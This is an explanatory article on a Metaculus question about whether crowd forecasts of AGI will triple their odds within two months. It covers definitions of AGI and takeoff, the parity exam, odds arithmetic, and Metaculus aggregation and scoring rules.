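# Will forecasts of AGI jump sharply? Crowd predictions of a sudden advance in AI, and how surprise is judged

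## What a sharp jump toward AGI is, and the terms used to forecast it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that matches people across a broad range of intellectual tasks. Since the late 2010s, forecasters have argued about when it will arrive, and whether it will follow a visible trend or come in a sharp jump that they didn't predict. Metaculus, a website where volunteers post probabilities for future events, has a long-running question called *Will AI progress surprise us by predictions of AGI jumping sharply?* It counts as a surprise if the odds that Metaculus forecasters give to a machine matching human experts triple within two months. By December 2024, 526 people had forecast on the question, and together they put the chance of such a jump at 80%.

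### AGI

The physicist Mark Gubrud used the term "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) in 1997 for systems that rival the human brain and can do almost any work that would otherwise need human intelligence. The computer scientist Shane Legg coined it again in 2001 without knowing of Gubrud's paper. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) recount this history in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*. They complain that people now use the term for all sorts of capable systems and have no clear way to measure how much progress remains. They propose testing a system on ten cognitive faculties, from perception to social cognition, and ranking it against a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education.

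*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) instead compares AI with a "well-educated adult". It splits general intelligence into ten abilities worth 10% each, and a system that scores 100% counts as AGI. OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) scored 27% and its GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%. Both scored zero for storing new long-term memories.

Because these standards differ so much, people looking at the same system can disagree by years about when AGI arrives. After OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, said he thought "we're there", and Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said that AGI had arrived. *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (AGI Society, 2026) points out that neither gave a definition or a test. In *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, Musser found researchers on both sides. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google dates AGI to the arrival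 of language models several years ago. Ben Goertzel, one of the field's pioneers, uses Astra but thinks it still lacks a creative spark.

"AGI" now often refers to both how broad a system's abilities are and how good it is at them. These can vary separately, since a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate. A forecast date for AGI therefore means little without a defined test, and each forecast question uses its own.

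### Takeoff and discontinuity

Takeoff is the passage from AI of roughly human ability to AI far beyond it. It is sharp if it takes months or less and gradual if it takes years or decades. *AI Takeoff*, an entry on LessWrong, a discussion site that hosted much of this debate, uses the same cutoff but the terms "hard" and "soft". Other writers use different cutoffs. Matthew Barnett's *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* collects about a dozen definitions, including one from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who reserves "fast" for minutes to days and calls anything from months to years "moderate". He would therefore call a six-month takeoff moderate, though it is hard by LessWrong's definition.

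The start and end of a takeoff are also loosely defined. In Planned Obsolescence's *Not all short timelines are created equal*, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra observes that people with the very earliest dates for AGI tend to mean a milder version of it, so they estimate a longer takeoff afterward. Cotra also warns against taking too much comfort from the word "slow", because even in a slow takeoff the world goes from automated science to something unrecognizable within years.

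*Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (2018), by AI Impacts, a research project that studies the future of AI, defines a discontinuity as an advance that pushes a measure of progress substantially above its past trend. The size of a discontinuity is the number of years the same improvement would have taken at the past rate of progress. In 2007, for instance, the ratings of chess programs jumped by slightly more than five years' worth of progress.

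An invented example shows why this differs from speed. Take two measures of AI ability that start and finish at the same place:

| Year | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measure A | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
| Measure B | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 32 |

Measure A has doubled every year, so extending its trend gives 32 for the last year, which is the value it reached. Its 16-point gain that year is larger than all its earlier gains combined, but it is not a discontinuity because it fits the trend. Measure B had been gaining one point a year, so the same method gives 6. It gained 27 points in the last year, which would have taken 27 years at the old pace.

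The size of a jump depends on the trend it is measured against, and somebody has to choose that trend. A straight line through the fourth and fifth values of measure A predicts 24 for the next value, which makes the actual 32 look like a small jump. AI Impacts acknowledges that it uses judgment in choosing the trend. Barnett raises the same worry with a historical example, noting that technology advanced much faster in the nineteenth century than in the eighteenth, so a forecaster who extrapolated from the eighteenth and did not foresee the industrial revolution would have been badly wrong.

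Writers often conflate a discontinuity with a fast takeoff, and *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* aims to separate them. The hardest case to classify is a feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research. Each step is only a little faster than the one before, so AI Impacts does not strictly count the loop as a discontinuity, but it grants that a quick enough loop would look much like one to the people living through it. A discontinuity can also occur within a gradual takeoff, for example if a measure leaps once and then barely moves for ten years.

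### Why a jump would matter

Metaculus took its reasons for asking about a jump from the AI Impacts page. According to that page, a discontinuity makes three things more likely: one party gaining a decisive strategic advantage, a single important "deployment" event, and other very sudden and surprising events.

Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) quotes Bostrom's definition of a decisive strategic advantage, which an actor has when its lead is "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". The size of a lead depends partly on whether progress jumps. If progress comes in many small steps, a team six months behind has slightly worse systems, but if it comes in one large step, the team that makes it may be far ahead of everyone else. Planned Obsolescence describes an extreme case in which a six-month lead in AI becomes a lead of centuries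 in weapons technology.

There are good reasons to doubt that things would go so smoothly for the leader. *Against racing to AGI* (July 2025) argues that slow progress in robotics could delay the manufacture of new weapons, that state actors could steal the leading model, and that rivals should be expected to try sabotage or even military strikes. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) allows that superintelligence might develop slowly enough for states and societies to adapt, and notes that at most one party could win such a race anyway. In *Will AI see sudden progress?*, Katja Grace, the founder of AI Impacts, thinks that somebody could take over the world even without a sudden jump in anything, though this seems less likely.

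The deployment event depends on how easily people can copy software. Once one AGI system exists, there could soon be a huge number of them. Whether that changes much overnight depends on what the copies replace. AI Impacts compares this to a new audio player, which can spread to any number of machines but replaces a player that was nearly as good on each one. On this argument, copying makes an existing jump bigger but does not create one. If the first AGI were far better than the systems before it, though, deploying it would itself be a sharp change.

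Some other sudden events could follow from steady progress. Boats that improve a little every year may one day reach the next island for the first time. AI Impacts responds that when crossing a threshold is valuable, people will spend heavily to cross it, and the cost will offset much of the gain. Its example is a gun that becomes a hundred times more useful once its bullets pass 500 metres per second. Makers would spend money to reach that speed until the better gun cost nearly a hundred times as much. Bullet speed might jump while the gun's value for money hardly changed. AI Impacts offers this as theory, without much evidence that markets behave so neatly.

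AI Impacts was not persuaded that AGI is especially likely to bring a large discontinuity. It judged the base rate of such discontinuities across all technologies to be extremely low and found none of the arguments for an exception convincing, but called the question open.

### Forecast questions, and who answers them

A forecast question is a question about the future with written rules for deciding the answer. Metaculus gives "When will the United States collapse?" as a bad example, because readers would disagree about what counts as a collapse. A better question asks what score a named report on political freedom will give the country in 2050. Answers can be a yes or no, a number, or a date.

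Resolution is the official decision on how a question came out. Metaculus administrators make it, and they follow the written text as closely as they can because forecasters have relied on it. A yes-or-no question can also resolve as "Ambiguous", when nobody can establish what happened, or as "Annulled", when events overturn something the question assumed. Metaculus scores no one in either case. This is a real risk for AGI questions, because one written years ago may name an exam that nobody ever holds.

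Metaculus is a forecasting platform where people submit probabilities. The site combines them into one number and scores each forecaster once the answer is known. A prediction market gets its number from trading. If a share that pays one dollar when an event happens sells for 80 cents, the traders are together treating the event as roughly 80% likely, and anyone who thinks that is too low can buy. Traders on Kalshi and Polymarket stake real money. Metaculus' *Less Noise, More Truth* stresses that Metaculus forecasters buy no shares and stake nothing; they compete for rankings, medals and some cash prizes. *Will AI progress surprise Metaculus?*, a market on the play-money site Manifold, copies the Metaculus question about a jump and resolves the same way. Its price has stood at 76%, close to the 80% on Metaculus.

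An opinion survey asks what people think or feel, and often there is no right answer to check against later. Some surveys do collect forecasts, but from a small group that the organizers pick. METR (2025), which evaluates AI systems, worked with the Forecasting Research Institute to ask 8 experts on AI forecasting and 10 superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts in past tournaments, how far AI might speed up progress and how that would affect society. A panel like this records opinion once, so sudden movements can only show up on a forecasting platform or market, where the forecast changes from day to day.

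### Odds

To judge whether a movement is large, forecasters often convert probabilities into odds. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen:

odds = p / (1 − p)

A probability of 50% is odds of 1, because 0.5 / 0.5 = 1. At 80% the odds are 0.8 / 0.2 = 4, and at 96% they are 0.96 / 0.04 = 24. To convert odds back to a probability, we divide the odds by the odds plus one, so odds of 4 give 4 / 5, or 80%.

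The reason to bother is that evidence multiplies odds. Suppose a forecaster reads a piece of news that is three times as likely to appear if AGI is near as it is if AGI is far off. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for learning from evidence, the forecaster should triple the odds that AGI is near, whatever they were before. What that does to the probability depends on where it started:

| Probability before | Odds before | Odds tripled | Probability after | Rise in points |
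|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.11 | 0.33 | 25% | 15 |
| 50% | 1 | 3 | 75% | 25 |
| 80% | 4 | 12 | 92.3% | 12.3 |
| 90% | 9 | 27 | 96.4% | 6.4 |
| 96% | 24 | 72 | 98.6% | 2.6 |

The same news moves one forecaster by 25 points and another by fewer than 3. Conversely, rises of ten points look identical on a chart of percentages but can take evidence of very different strength. A rise from 50% to 60% takes evidence that multiplies the odds by 1.5. The factor is 2.25 for a rise from 80% to 90%, and about 12 for a rise from 89% to 99%.

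The two scales can give different impressions of the same revision. In *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, a 2026 Redwood Research post about large software engineering jobs, the author reports raising the probability that AI research and development will be fully automated by the end of 2028 from around 15% to a bit below 30%. The probability nearly doubled, which sounds dramatic, but the odds rose from about 0.18 to at most 0.43, a factor of about 2.4, which falls short of the tripling standard.

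### Three things people call a surprise

"Surprise" has at least three meanings in this debate, and Metaculus has used them all. The site's essay *Are We Surprised by AI Milestones?* compares outcomes with forecasts, field by field, to judge whether AI's achievements surprised the community. The question about a jump opens with AI Impacts' definition of a break in a trend, but it resolves based on a sudden revision of the forecasts.

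An outcome can be surprising even if the forecasts don't change. Suppose forecasters give a 5% chance that an AI system will pass some exam by December, the question closes to new forecasts in June, and a system passes in December. The crowd was badly wrong, and there are formal measures of how wrong it was. But its forecast never jumped, and test scores may have been rising smoothly all year, in a trend the forecasters misread.

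Forecasts can also jump before the outcome is known. The Redwood Research revision concerns an event that may or may not happen by the end of 2028, so nobody can yet say whether the old estimate or the new one was more accurate. A crowd's estimate may change because many new people joined or because someone posted a persuasive argument, even if every measured trend continues as before.

Forecasters can also expect a break in a trend. If a laboratory announces in spring that it will run a known method on a much larger computer in autumn, forecasters may give a 95% chance that benchmark scores will leap by the end of the year. When the leap comes, it is a discontinuity by AI Impacts' definition, perhaps a large one, but the forecasts hardly change.

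## The Metaculus question on whether AGI forecasts will jump

A user called Tamay wrote Metaculus question 1394, *Will AI progress surprise us by predictions of AGI jumping sharply?* In the background text, which *Will AI progress surprise Metaculus?* copies in full, Tamay uses AI Impacts' definition of a discontinuity and adds a worry about "lumpy" progress, which comes in a few large packages instead of many small ones and so may arrive faster than the past record suggests.

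Tamay then had to turn this worry into something a Metaculus administrator could check. Tamay chose to track another Metaculus forecast, rather than extend the trend on a benchmark and wait for a result far above it. Metaculus already had a question, number 384, on whether a machine will match graduate students in a set exam before 2040. Question 1394 resolves Yes if the forecast on this "parity question" rises fast enough.

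AI Impacts published its definition on 23 February 2018, so Tamay's question almost certainly opened after that. It existed by the summer of 2022, when Metaculus' essay on AI milestones linked to it to explain the word "surprised". By October 2024 the median was 80% and the mean was 76.8%. The question was still open that December, when Metaculus gave a range of 69% to 90% around the median. The copy on Manifold was still trading in December 2025, at 76%, down from 77% in September, so the original had probably not resolved by then. Only 15 people had traded on the copy, so its probability deserves little weight.

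### The parity question and its exam

Anthony (2016), in *Will there be Human-machine intelligence parity before 2040?*, proposed a single exam to test whether machines have matched human intelligence. The question opened on 1 December 2016. Forecasting closes on 1 January 2035, five years before Metaculus plans to resolve the question on 1 January 2040, so a machine could still pass the exam after forecasters can no longer revise their predictions.

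A month after it opened, Metaculus' *When will AI arrive?* (2017) introduced a wider series of AI questions. Many concerned a single skill, such as driving a truck, transcribing speech, or playing poker or Angry Birds. Anthony's exam was meant to test a much wider range of skills in one sitting.

Three expert interviewers examine a machine and three graduate students, one each from physics, mathematics and computer science. The students come from the top 25 research universities, and the interviewers do not help choose them. The interviewers write their own questions, designed to favour the humans, and send the same ones electronically to all four candidates over two hours. Candidates have full internet access but may not consult other people. A disinterested third party then marks the answers without knowing who wrote them. The machine passes if it outscores at least two of the three students.

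Everyone gets the same questions, so each student has to answer many outside their own subject. Suppose the interviewers set ten questions in each of the three subjects. If every student answers nine correctly in their own subject and four in each of the others, they each score 17. A machine that answers six correctly in every subject scores 18 and beats all three students, though it is weaker than the specialist in each subject. The interviewers can offset this advantage by choosing questions that are hard for machines, which is presumably why Anthony told them to favour the humans.

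The "predictions of AGI" in the title of question 1394 are only about this exam, which is narrower than most definitions of AGI. Its two hours of questions hardly test long-term memory, and they don't test robotics, long projects or dealing with other people. Tamay describes the exam as a comparison with human experts, but graduate students are less expert than the leading people in their fields.

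The rule against outside help is outdated because it covers only humans. Anthony assumed that the candidate machine would not be available on the internet, so students couldn't ask it for answers, but they could still ask a different AI system. The machine might then have to beat students who were copying from another machine. To prevent this, Manifold's *Human-machine intelligence parity achieved before 2030*, a market that borrows the exam and sets an earlier deadline, bars candidates from consulting other AI systems. Under its rules, whoever runs the exam should also try to remove AI-written answers from search results.

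Nobody appears to have held the exam. A pass would have settled both questions, but Anthony's was still open in November 2025, and the Manifold market was trading at 74% in May 2026. A failed attempt would be easier to miss, because the questions would stay open in case a later machine passed.

The nearest stand-in for Anthony's exam is GPQA, a benchmark of PhD-level science questions. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) reports that GPT-4 did only marginally better on it than random guessing, and that 18 months later the best reasoning models outperformed PhD-level experts. This is good evidence that a machine could do well in the exam, but GPQA is a fixed set of questions, while the interviewers would write fresh ones to help the humans. One trader on Manifold, who had just bought Yes, commented that language models were already basically expert-level on at least some types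 of exam question, but the interviewers would look for other types.

It is unclear what happens if nobody ever holds the exam. Anthony worded the question on the assumption that somebody will hold it before 2040, so the forecast is best read as the chance that a machine passes if the exam takes place. If it never does, Metaculus could annul the question and leave the 96% forecast unscored, even if everybody agreed that machines were far past the required level.

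Something similar happened with Metaculus' *2018 Winograd Schema AI challenge* (2016), which opened two weeks after the parity question. It was about whether programs would make significant progress in a contest to work out what a pronoun refers to. The organizers cancelled the contest, and in June 2018 Metaculus resolved the question as Ambiguous. If nobody runs the exam on a leading system in 2029 and no machine has passed by then, the Manifold market will instead resolve to its author's own estimate of the chance that an existing system could pass. That guarantees an answer, but it means traders are partly betting on one person's opinion.

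### What counts as a tripling

The rule requires two forecasts on the parity question to triple. One is the Community Prediction, a median that gives recent forecasts more weight. The other is the Metaculus Prediction, which weighted forecasters by their past performance.

Among Tamay's examples of a large enough rise are 60% becoming at least 81.8% and 70% becoming at least 87.5%. For any starting probability p, the forecast needed is:

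3p / (1 + 2p)

With p at 0.6, this is 1.8 / 2.2, or 81.8%. The remaining doubt, meaning the probability that no machine passes, falls from 1 − p to:

(1 − p) / (1 + 2p)

At 50% the denominator is 2, so tripling the odds halves the doubt. Near 100% the denominator is almost 3, so tripling the odds cuts the doubt to about a third. For the odds to triple from a forecast of 96%, the doubt must fall from 4 percentage points to about 1.4, which brings the forecast to 98.6%.

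Metaculus doesn't accept forecasts above 99.9%, which is odds of 999 to 1. The odds can therefore triple from any starting point up to 333 to 1, or 99.7%. All known forecasts on the parity question have been below that, so the cap doesn't rule out a Yes. Crowd forecasts do sometimes get close to the cap. For example, Metaculus forecasters have put a 99.8% chance on an AI reading a novel and reliably answering questions about it before 2030.

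Rounding starts to matter near the top of the scale. A forecast displayed as 96% may be anything from 95.5% to 96.5%. It would need to reach about 98.5% from the low end of that range or about 98.8% from the high end, so an administrator would need the unrounded figures to settle a close case.

Only a rise in the crowd's forecast counts toward question 1394, though many forecasters would also call a large fall a surprise. If AI research stalled and the forecast fell from 97.5% to 92.9%, for example, the odds would drop to a third of what they were.

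Tamay also set no minimum time for the higher forecast to last. If a false report of a passed exam raised both aggregates for a day before forecasters learned the truth and reversed their changes, that day would be enough on a literal reading. An administrator might hesitate to resolve the question on a hoax, but the wording contains no exception for one.

### How the parity forecast has moved

The earliest dated reading is from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), which gives a median of 54% in mid-April 2021. On a separate Metaculus question, about when the first AGI would be publicly known, the median at that time was 2038. The two medians are fairly consistent, because a crowd that gives even odds to AGI by 2038 should put the chance by 2040 slightly above half. The questions use different tests, though, so the match may be partly luck.

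By October 2024 the median on Anthony's question was 97.5%, with 1,386 forecasters. In November 2025 it was 96%, with about 2,800.

| Date | Forecast | Odds | Odds tripled | Forecast needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | 54% | 1.17 | 3.52 | 77.9% |
| October 2024 | 97.5% | 39 | 117 | 99.15% |
| November 2025 | 96% | 24 | 72 | 98.6% |

The odds grew about 33-fold in the three and a half years between the first two readings. At a constant rate, they would have grown by about 18% every two months and tripled about every 13 months. To meet Tamay's standard, they had to climb at more than six times that rate for two months.

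It may have done so, since forecasts tend to move in bursts and OpenAI released GPT-4 during this period. But three readings aren't enough to tell what happened between them, and the Metaculus Prediction would also have had to triple.

The forecasts on question 1394 suggest that no window had met the rule by late 2024. Most of the known climb was over by then, yet the crowd still put the chance of a qualifying jump at 80%. If forecasters had seen such a jump, their forecasts should have been close to 99%, and someone would have had good reason to ask an administrator to resolve the question. This evidence is indirect, because forecasters may not have checked the record and many of the forecasts may have been old. The daily values of both aggregates would show whether any window met the rule.

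Tamay wrote "any two-month period" and gave no starting date. Taken literally, the phrase covers the first weeks of the parity question in December 2016, when a few newcomers could have moved the median a long way. Administrators would probably count only the time after question 1394 opened, since otherwise the question might already have been settled before Tamay asked it.

The small decline after October 2024 makes a tripling slightly easier, because it cut the odds by more than a third, from 39 to 24. If the crowd went back to 97.5%, that alone would multiply the odds by 1.6.

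### A Yes without a jump, and a jump without a Yes

Question 1394 could resolve Yes even if nothing sudden happened to AI. Suppose AI improves steadily for years, with no break in any trend, and a university finally holds the exam in 2031. If the parity forecast is 97% beforehand and forecasters move to 99.9% when the machine passes, the odds rise from about 32 to 999. That is a 31-fold increase in a day, ten times what the rule requires.

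Even announcing the exam might be enough. Some forecasters may stay below 99% because they doubt that anyone will organize it, despite what Anthony told them to assume. If the university books a room and the crowd moves from 97% to 99%, the odds have slightly more than tripled.

This may account for much of the 80%. Forecasters on the parity question think a pass before 2040 is very likely. If a pass comes before forecasting closes in 2035, it could produce the tripling by itself, even if the progress leading to it was smooth. A forecaster could therefore give a high probability on question 1394 while firmly believing in gradual progress.

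How this question resolves depends partly on when administrators close the parity question. If they leave it open for a few days after an AI passes the test, the record will include the forecasts that quickly rise to the maximum allowed. If they retroactively set the closing time to just before the result came out, they may discard the forecasts that would have tripled the odds.

The rule can also miss a real jump. Suppose a laboratory makes ten years' worth of progress in a month, when the parity forecast is 97.5%. The crowd already expected machines to reach this level by 2040, so the breakthrough mostly changes the date it expects. The remaining doubt may be about whether anyone will hold the exam, whether the interviewers will find some trick question, or whether Metaculus will annul the question. A better machine doesn't remove all of that doubt, so the forecast might rise only to 98.5%,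 short of the 99.15% needed.

Medians make this problem worse. For example, five forecasters might give 40%, 70%, 97.5%, 99% and 99.5%, for a median of 97.5% and a mean of 81.2%. A breakthrough then convinces the two doubters, the most surprised of the five, and both move to 97%. The mean rises to 98%, but the median, which is the number that counts, stays at 97.5% because nobody has crossed it.

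The real crowd was similarly split. In October 2024 the mean on Anthony's question was 83.2%, more than 14 points below the median. If both figures come from the same forecasts, the less confident half of the crowd averaged at most 69%. Many forecasters could have changed their minds almost completely without moving the Community Prediction.

The parity question also cannot capture progress beyond the level of its exam. It resolves once a machine has outscored two graduate students. If AI then went from that level to far beyond any human in a few weeks, that would be a sharp takeoff by any definition, but the parity forecast could not jump because the question would already have resolved. Many of the worries about decisive advantage that Tamay took from AI Impacts concern this later period.

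### A missing aggregate and an unclear deadline

Metaculus deprecated the Metaculus Prediction in November 2024. It is one of the two aggregates that must triple under Tamay's rule, so if no qualifying window had occurred by then, forecasts can no longer meet the rule as written.

Administrators could follow the question's literal wording and resolve it No at the deadline, since a forecast that Metaculus no longer produces cannot triple. But forecasters who had correctly predicted a huge jump would then lose points because of a change to the website. Administrators could instead use the Community Prediction alone. This would let the question continue but make Yes easier to reach than under the original terms, because one aggregate can triple while the other lags. Or they could annul the question and score nobody. Annulment seems to fit the site's policy best, since Tamay plainly assumed that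 both aggregates would continue to exist.

Another Metaculus question, on when an AI program will be better than humans at making Metaculus forecasts, may be a precedent. It also depended on the site's own numbers, and Metaculus had annulled it by June 2026. The site gives no reason for the annulment, which may have had nothing to do with the change of aggregates.

Forecasters did not visibly react to the loss of the second aggregate. The median on question 1394 was 80% in both October and December 2024, with 526 forecasters each time. Perhaps they expected administrators to fall back on the Community Prediction, but it is at least as likely that few of them were still following the question. The 80% is hard to interpret because it mixes beliefs about AI with beliefs about how Metaculus will handle a rule that no longer works, and because some of the forecasts may have been made before the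 rule broke.

The deadline is uncertain too. Both aggregates must triple before "its close date", but Tamay doesn't say which question "its" refers to. It could be the parity question, which is the nearest noun and closes on 1 January 2035, or question 1394 itself. The Manifold copy runs until 2035, which suggests that its creator had the parity question's date in mind, but Metaculus doesn't have to follow that reading. If question 1394 closes earlier, there are fewer windows for a jump, so a Yes is less likely.

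### Should beliefs be the measure?

Despite these faults, there is a good argument for watching beliefs. Nobody has to choose a trend first, and a forecaster can consider all the evidence, including benchmark scores, the price of computer chips, new training methods and rumours from the laboratories. Suppose that within two months a cheaper training method appears, a robot learns an unfamiliar job in a day, and a model solves a problem that experts thought was years away. Each may depart only slightly from its own trend, but if each independently multiplies the odds of parity by 1.5, together they multiply the odds by almost 3.4, enough for a tripling. The forecaster can also ignore an impressive score on a benchmark that has little to do with general ability.

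Tamay also set the threshold in advance. The Metaculus essay on AI milestones had none, as its author admitted, and its verdict on image generation was "Kinda". As long as the forecasts exist, two people applying a numerical rule to them should reach the same answer.

The main objection is that a forecast measures the crowd's opinion rather than progress in AI. The number of forecasters listed on the parity question roughly doubled between October 2024 and November 2025. The forecast moved little, but that many new forecasters can shift it without any news. People who have forecast Yes on question 1394 can also raise their own forecasts on the parity question, though it would take a great many of them to move the median of 2,800 people.

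Whether beliefs are a good measure depends on how closely the forecasters follow AI, and on whether the question lets their answers change when their expectations do. Anthony's parity question now leaves very little room for that. The median date on Metaculus for the first general AI system moved from February 2033 in June 2026 to November 2030 later that year. But somebody who moves from 2033 to 2030 already expected AI to arrive before 2040, and may have no reason to change their answer to the parity question.

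A jump would be easier to detect on a question with a closer deadline. Metaculus' *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (2020), about a long-standing bet on whether a machine can pass for human in conversation, stood at 85% in September 2025. Tripling those odds would bring the forecast to 94.4%, a rise of more than nine points, which is far easier to distinguish from rounding or a few changed votes. The forecast would still jump to the cap on the day a machine passed.

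## How Metaculus combines forecasts and scores them

The forecast on the parity question combines the forecasts of up to 2,800 people into one number, and there are several reasonable ways to combine them. In October 2024 the median was 97.5% and the mean was 83.2%, so the odds were almost eight times as high using the median as using the mean.

### The Community Prediction

A forecaster on a yes-or-no question sets a slider to a probability and can change it until the question closes. To combine the forecasts, Metaculus keeps only the latest one from each person. It numbers them from 1 for the oldest to N for the newest, and gives forecast number n a weight of:

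e^√n

Here e is about 2.718. The table shows the weights for five forecasts, and two orders in which the same five people might have posted them.

| Position | Weight | Share of total | Order A | Order B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (oldest) | 2.7 | 9% | 60% | 99% |
| 2 | 4.1 | 14% | 80% | 98% |
| 3 | 5.7 | 19% | 97% | 97% |
| 4 | 7.4 | 25% | 98% | 80% |
| 5 (newest) | 9.4 | 32% | 99% | 60% |

The Community Prediction is the weighted median. To find it, we sort the forecasts from lowest to highest and add up their shares of the total weight until the sum passes 50%. In order A, the forecasts of 60%, 80% and 97% have 43% of the weight, and the next forecast, 98%, brings the sum to 68%, so the Community Prediction is 98%. In order B, the forecasts of 60% and 80% already have 57% of the weight, so the Community Prediction is 80%.

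Metaculus also lets people "reaffirm" a forecast, which resubmits the same number with a new date. If the three confident forecasters in order B did this, their forecasts would become the newest and the Community Prediction would rise from 80% to 97% or 98%. The odds would go up at least eightfold without anybody changing their mind. A large crowd is harder to move, but Metaculus' rule of thumb is that only about √N people need to post or update to change the Community Prediction substantially, which is 53 people for a crowd of 2,800. By the formula, the newest 70 or so of those 2,800 forecasts have half the total weight, so a group of that size could move the parity forecast to any value it chose, at least until other people updated.

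The weights depend on the order of the forecasts, not their dates. A forecast can lose most of its weight in a few days on a busy question, while a two-year-old forecast may still be among the newest on a quiet one.

Forecasters can also withdraw. In an example from Metaculus, Alex forecasts 80%, Bailey 60% and Cedar 20%, so the median is 60%. When Bailey withdraws, the Community Prediction drops ten points to 50%, the median of the remaining two, although neither Alex nor Cedar has changed their forecast.

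By default, Metaculus now withdraws a forecast once it has stood for 10% of the question's lifetime without an update. For the parity question, which is open for 18 years, that is about 22 months. This removes stale forecasts, but it can also move the aggregate for reasons that have little to do with AI. If mostly doubters lose interest in a question, the Community Prediction will drift upward as their forecasts expire. Withdrawals also make the active crowd smaller than the forecast count shown on the page. If only a tenth of the 2,800 forecasts still stood, the newest 20 or so would have half the weight.

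### The Metaculus Prediction

Besides weighting forecasters by their past performance, the Metaculus Prediction "extremized" the result, which means pushing it toward 0% or 100%.

Extremizing can improve a combined forecast because forecasters often know different things. Suppose two people start at 50%, and each finds a separate piece of evidence that multiplies the odds by 4. Both now forecast 80%, so any average of the two is also 80%. Somebody who had seen both pieces would have odds of 16 to 1, or 94%. A common correction is to raise the average odds to a power greater than 1. With a power of 1.5, odds of 4 to 1 become 8 to 1, or 89%. If the two had read the same article instead, 80% would have been right and the correction would have made the forecast worse.

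An extremized forecast also moves more than the forecasts it comes from. With a power of 1.5, the extremized odds triple when the underlying odds rise only 2.1-fold. The actual Metaculus model was more complicated, but this example illustrates how one of the two aggregates in Tamay's rule could triple well before the other.

Despite its complexity, the Metaculus Prediction was only slightly more accurate than the Community Prediction. A forecast's Brier score is the square of the difference between the probability and the outcome, with Yes counted as 1 and No as 0, so lower is better. On questions that resolved in 2021, the Metaculus Prediction averaged 0.107 and the Community Prediction 0.108. Vasco Grilo's *Exploring Metaculus community predictions* covers a wider set of questions and reports averages of 0.122 and 0.127, respectively. The Metaculus Prediction was deprecated in November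 2024, but its record up to then is still available in a tool called the Aggregation Explorer.

### How the choice of aggregate can hide or create a jump

If we instead give the five forecasts from the table (60%, 80%, 97%, 98% and 99%) equal weights, their median is 97% and their mean is 86.8%. A third option is the geometric mean of the odds, which is the fifth root of their product. The odds are 1.5, 4, 32.3, 49 and 99, so their geometric mean is about 15.7, or a probability of 94%.

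Now a breakthrough persuades the two doubters, and both move to 97%.

| Aggregate | Before | After | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 97% | 97% | 1 |
| Geometric mean of odds | 94.0% | 97.8% | 2.8 |
| Mean | 86.8% | 97.6% | 6.2 |

By the mean, this is twice the jump that the tripling rule asks for, while the geometric mean falls just short of the threshold.

The median can also exaggerate a change in the crowd's forecasts. Suppose the forecasts are 60%, 80%, 90%, 97% and 98%, and the person in the middle goes from 90% to 97%. The odds of the median more than triple, rising 3.6-fold, because one person out of five moved by seven points. The odds of the mean rise by only 12%. In a crowd of hundreds, a single person usually can't do this because other forecasts are close to the middle one. But if the crowd is split into two camps, the median can quickly cross the gap between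 them.

The geometric mean of odds has a clear advantage for measuring a jump because it triples when every forecaster sees the same news and triples their odds. The median triples too, but the odds of the mean would rise only 2.6-fold in the first example. However, the geometric mean is sensitive to a few people at the extremes. One person who posts 0.1% as a joke pulls it down much further than someone who posts 20%, while both have the same effect on the median. Metaculus says it wants an aggregate that responds to big changes of opinion but is fairly insensitive to outliers. These aims conflict when the first people to see a change coming are outliers.

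Another approach, described in *Kairosis* (Hassoun, Powell and MacKay, 2024), is to estimate for each moment the probability that forecasts before and after it follow different distributions. The method then calculates a weighted median that gives more weight to forecasts made after the shift had probably happened. For example, if it assigns a 90% probability to a shift in the first week of May, forecasts from before that week get at most a tenth of the weight of the newest ones. Metaculus' own formula discounts old forecasts at the same rate whether or not anything has happened.

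### The log score

The rule that Metaculus uses to score forecasters affects what they post. A simple rule that awarded the probability a forecaster gave to what happened, so that 80% on a Yes scored 0.8, would reward exaggeration. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* illustrates this with a question on whether a fair die will land on six. The honest forecast of 17% scores 0.72 on average, while a forecast of 5% averages 0.8.

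The log score instead takes the natural logarithm of the probability given to what happened:

log score = ln(p)

A forecast of 100% on the right answer scores 0, and any other forecast scores below 0. In the die example, an honest forecast of 17% scores −0.45 on average, compared with −0.54 for an exaggerated forecast of 5%.

To see why honesty pays in general, suppose a forecaster believes that the chance of Yes is q but posts p. The score they expect is:

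q × ln(p) + (1 − q) × ln(1 − p)

This is highest where its slope with respect to p is zero:

q / p = (1 − q) / (1 − p)

The only solution is p = q. A rule with this property is called "proper". The Brier score is also proper, but the log score penalizes confident mistakes far more. Under the log score, moving from 99% to 99.9%, which multiplies the odds by about ten, gains 0.009 if the answer is Yes and loses 2.3 if it is No. Near the top of the scale, then, a forecaster who triples their odds risks a large loss for a very small gain. If they believe the new number, the change still raises their expected score, but only slightly.

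### Baseline and Peer scores

Log scores on yes-or-no questions are never above zero, and people found that confusing. Metaculus therefore rescales them so that a forecast of 50% scores 0 and a perfect forecast scores 100. Only one straight-line rescaling does both:

Baseline score = 100 × (1 + log₂ p)

The logarithm is now to base 2, and p is still the probability given to what happened. For a forecast of 80%, log₂ 0.8 is −0.32, so a Yes scores +68. If the answer is No, p is 20%, log₂ 0.2 is −2.32, and the score is −132. Somebody who believes 80% can compare the options:

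| Forecast posted | Score if Yes | Score if No | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | +26 | −32 | +15 |
| 75% | +58 | −100 | +27 |
| 80% | +68 | −132 | +28 |
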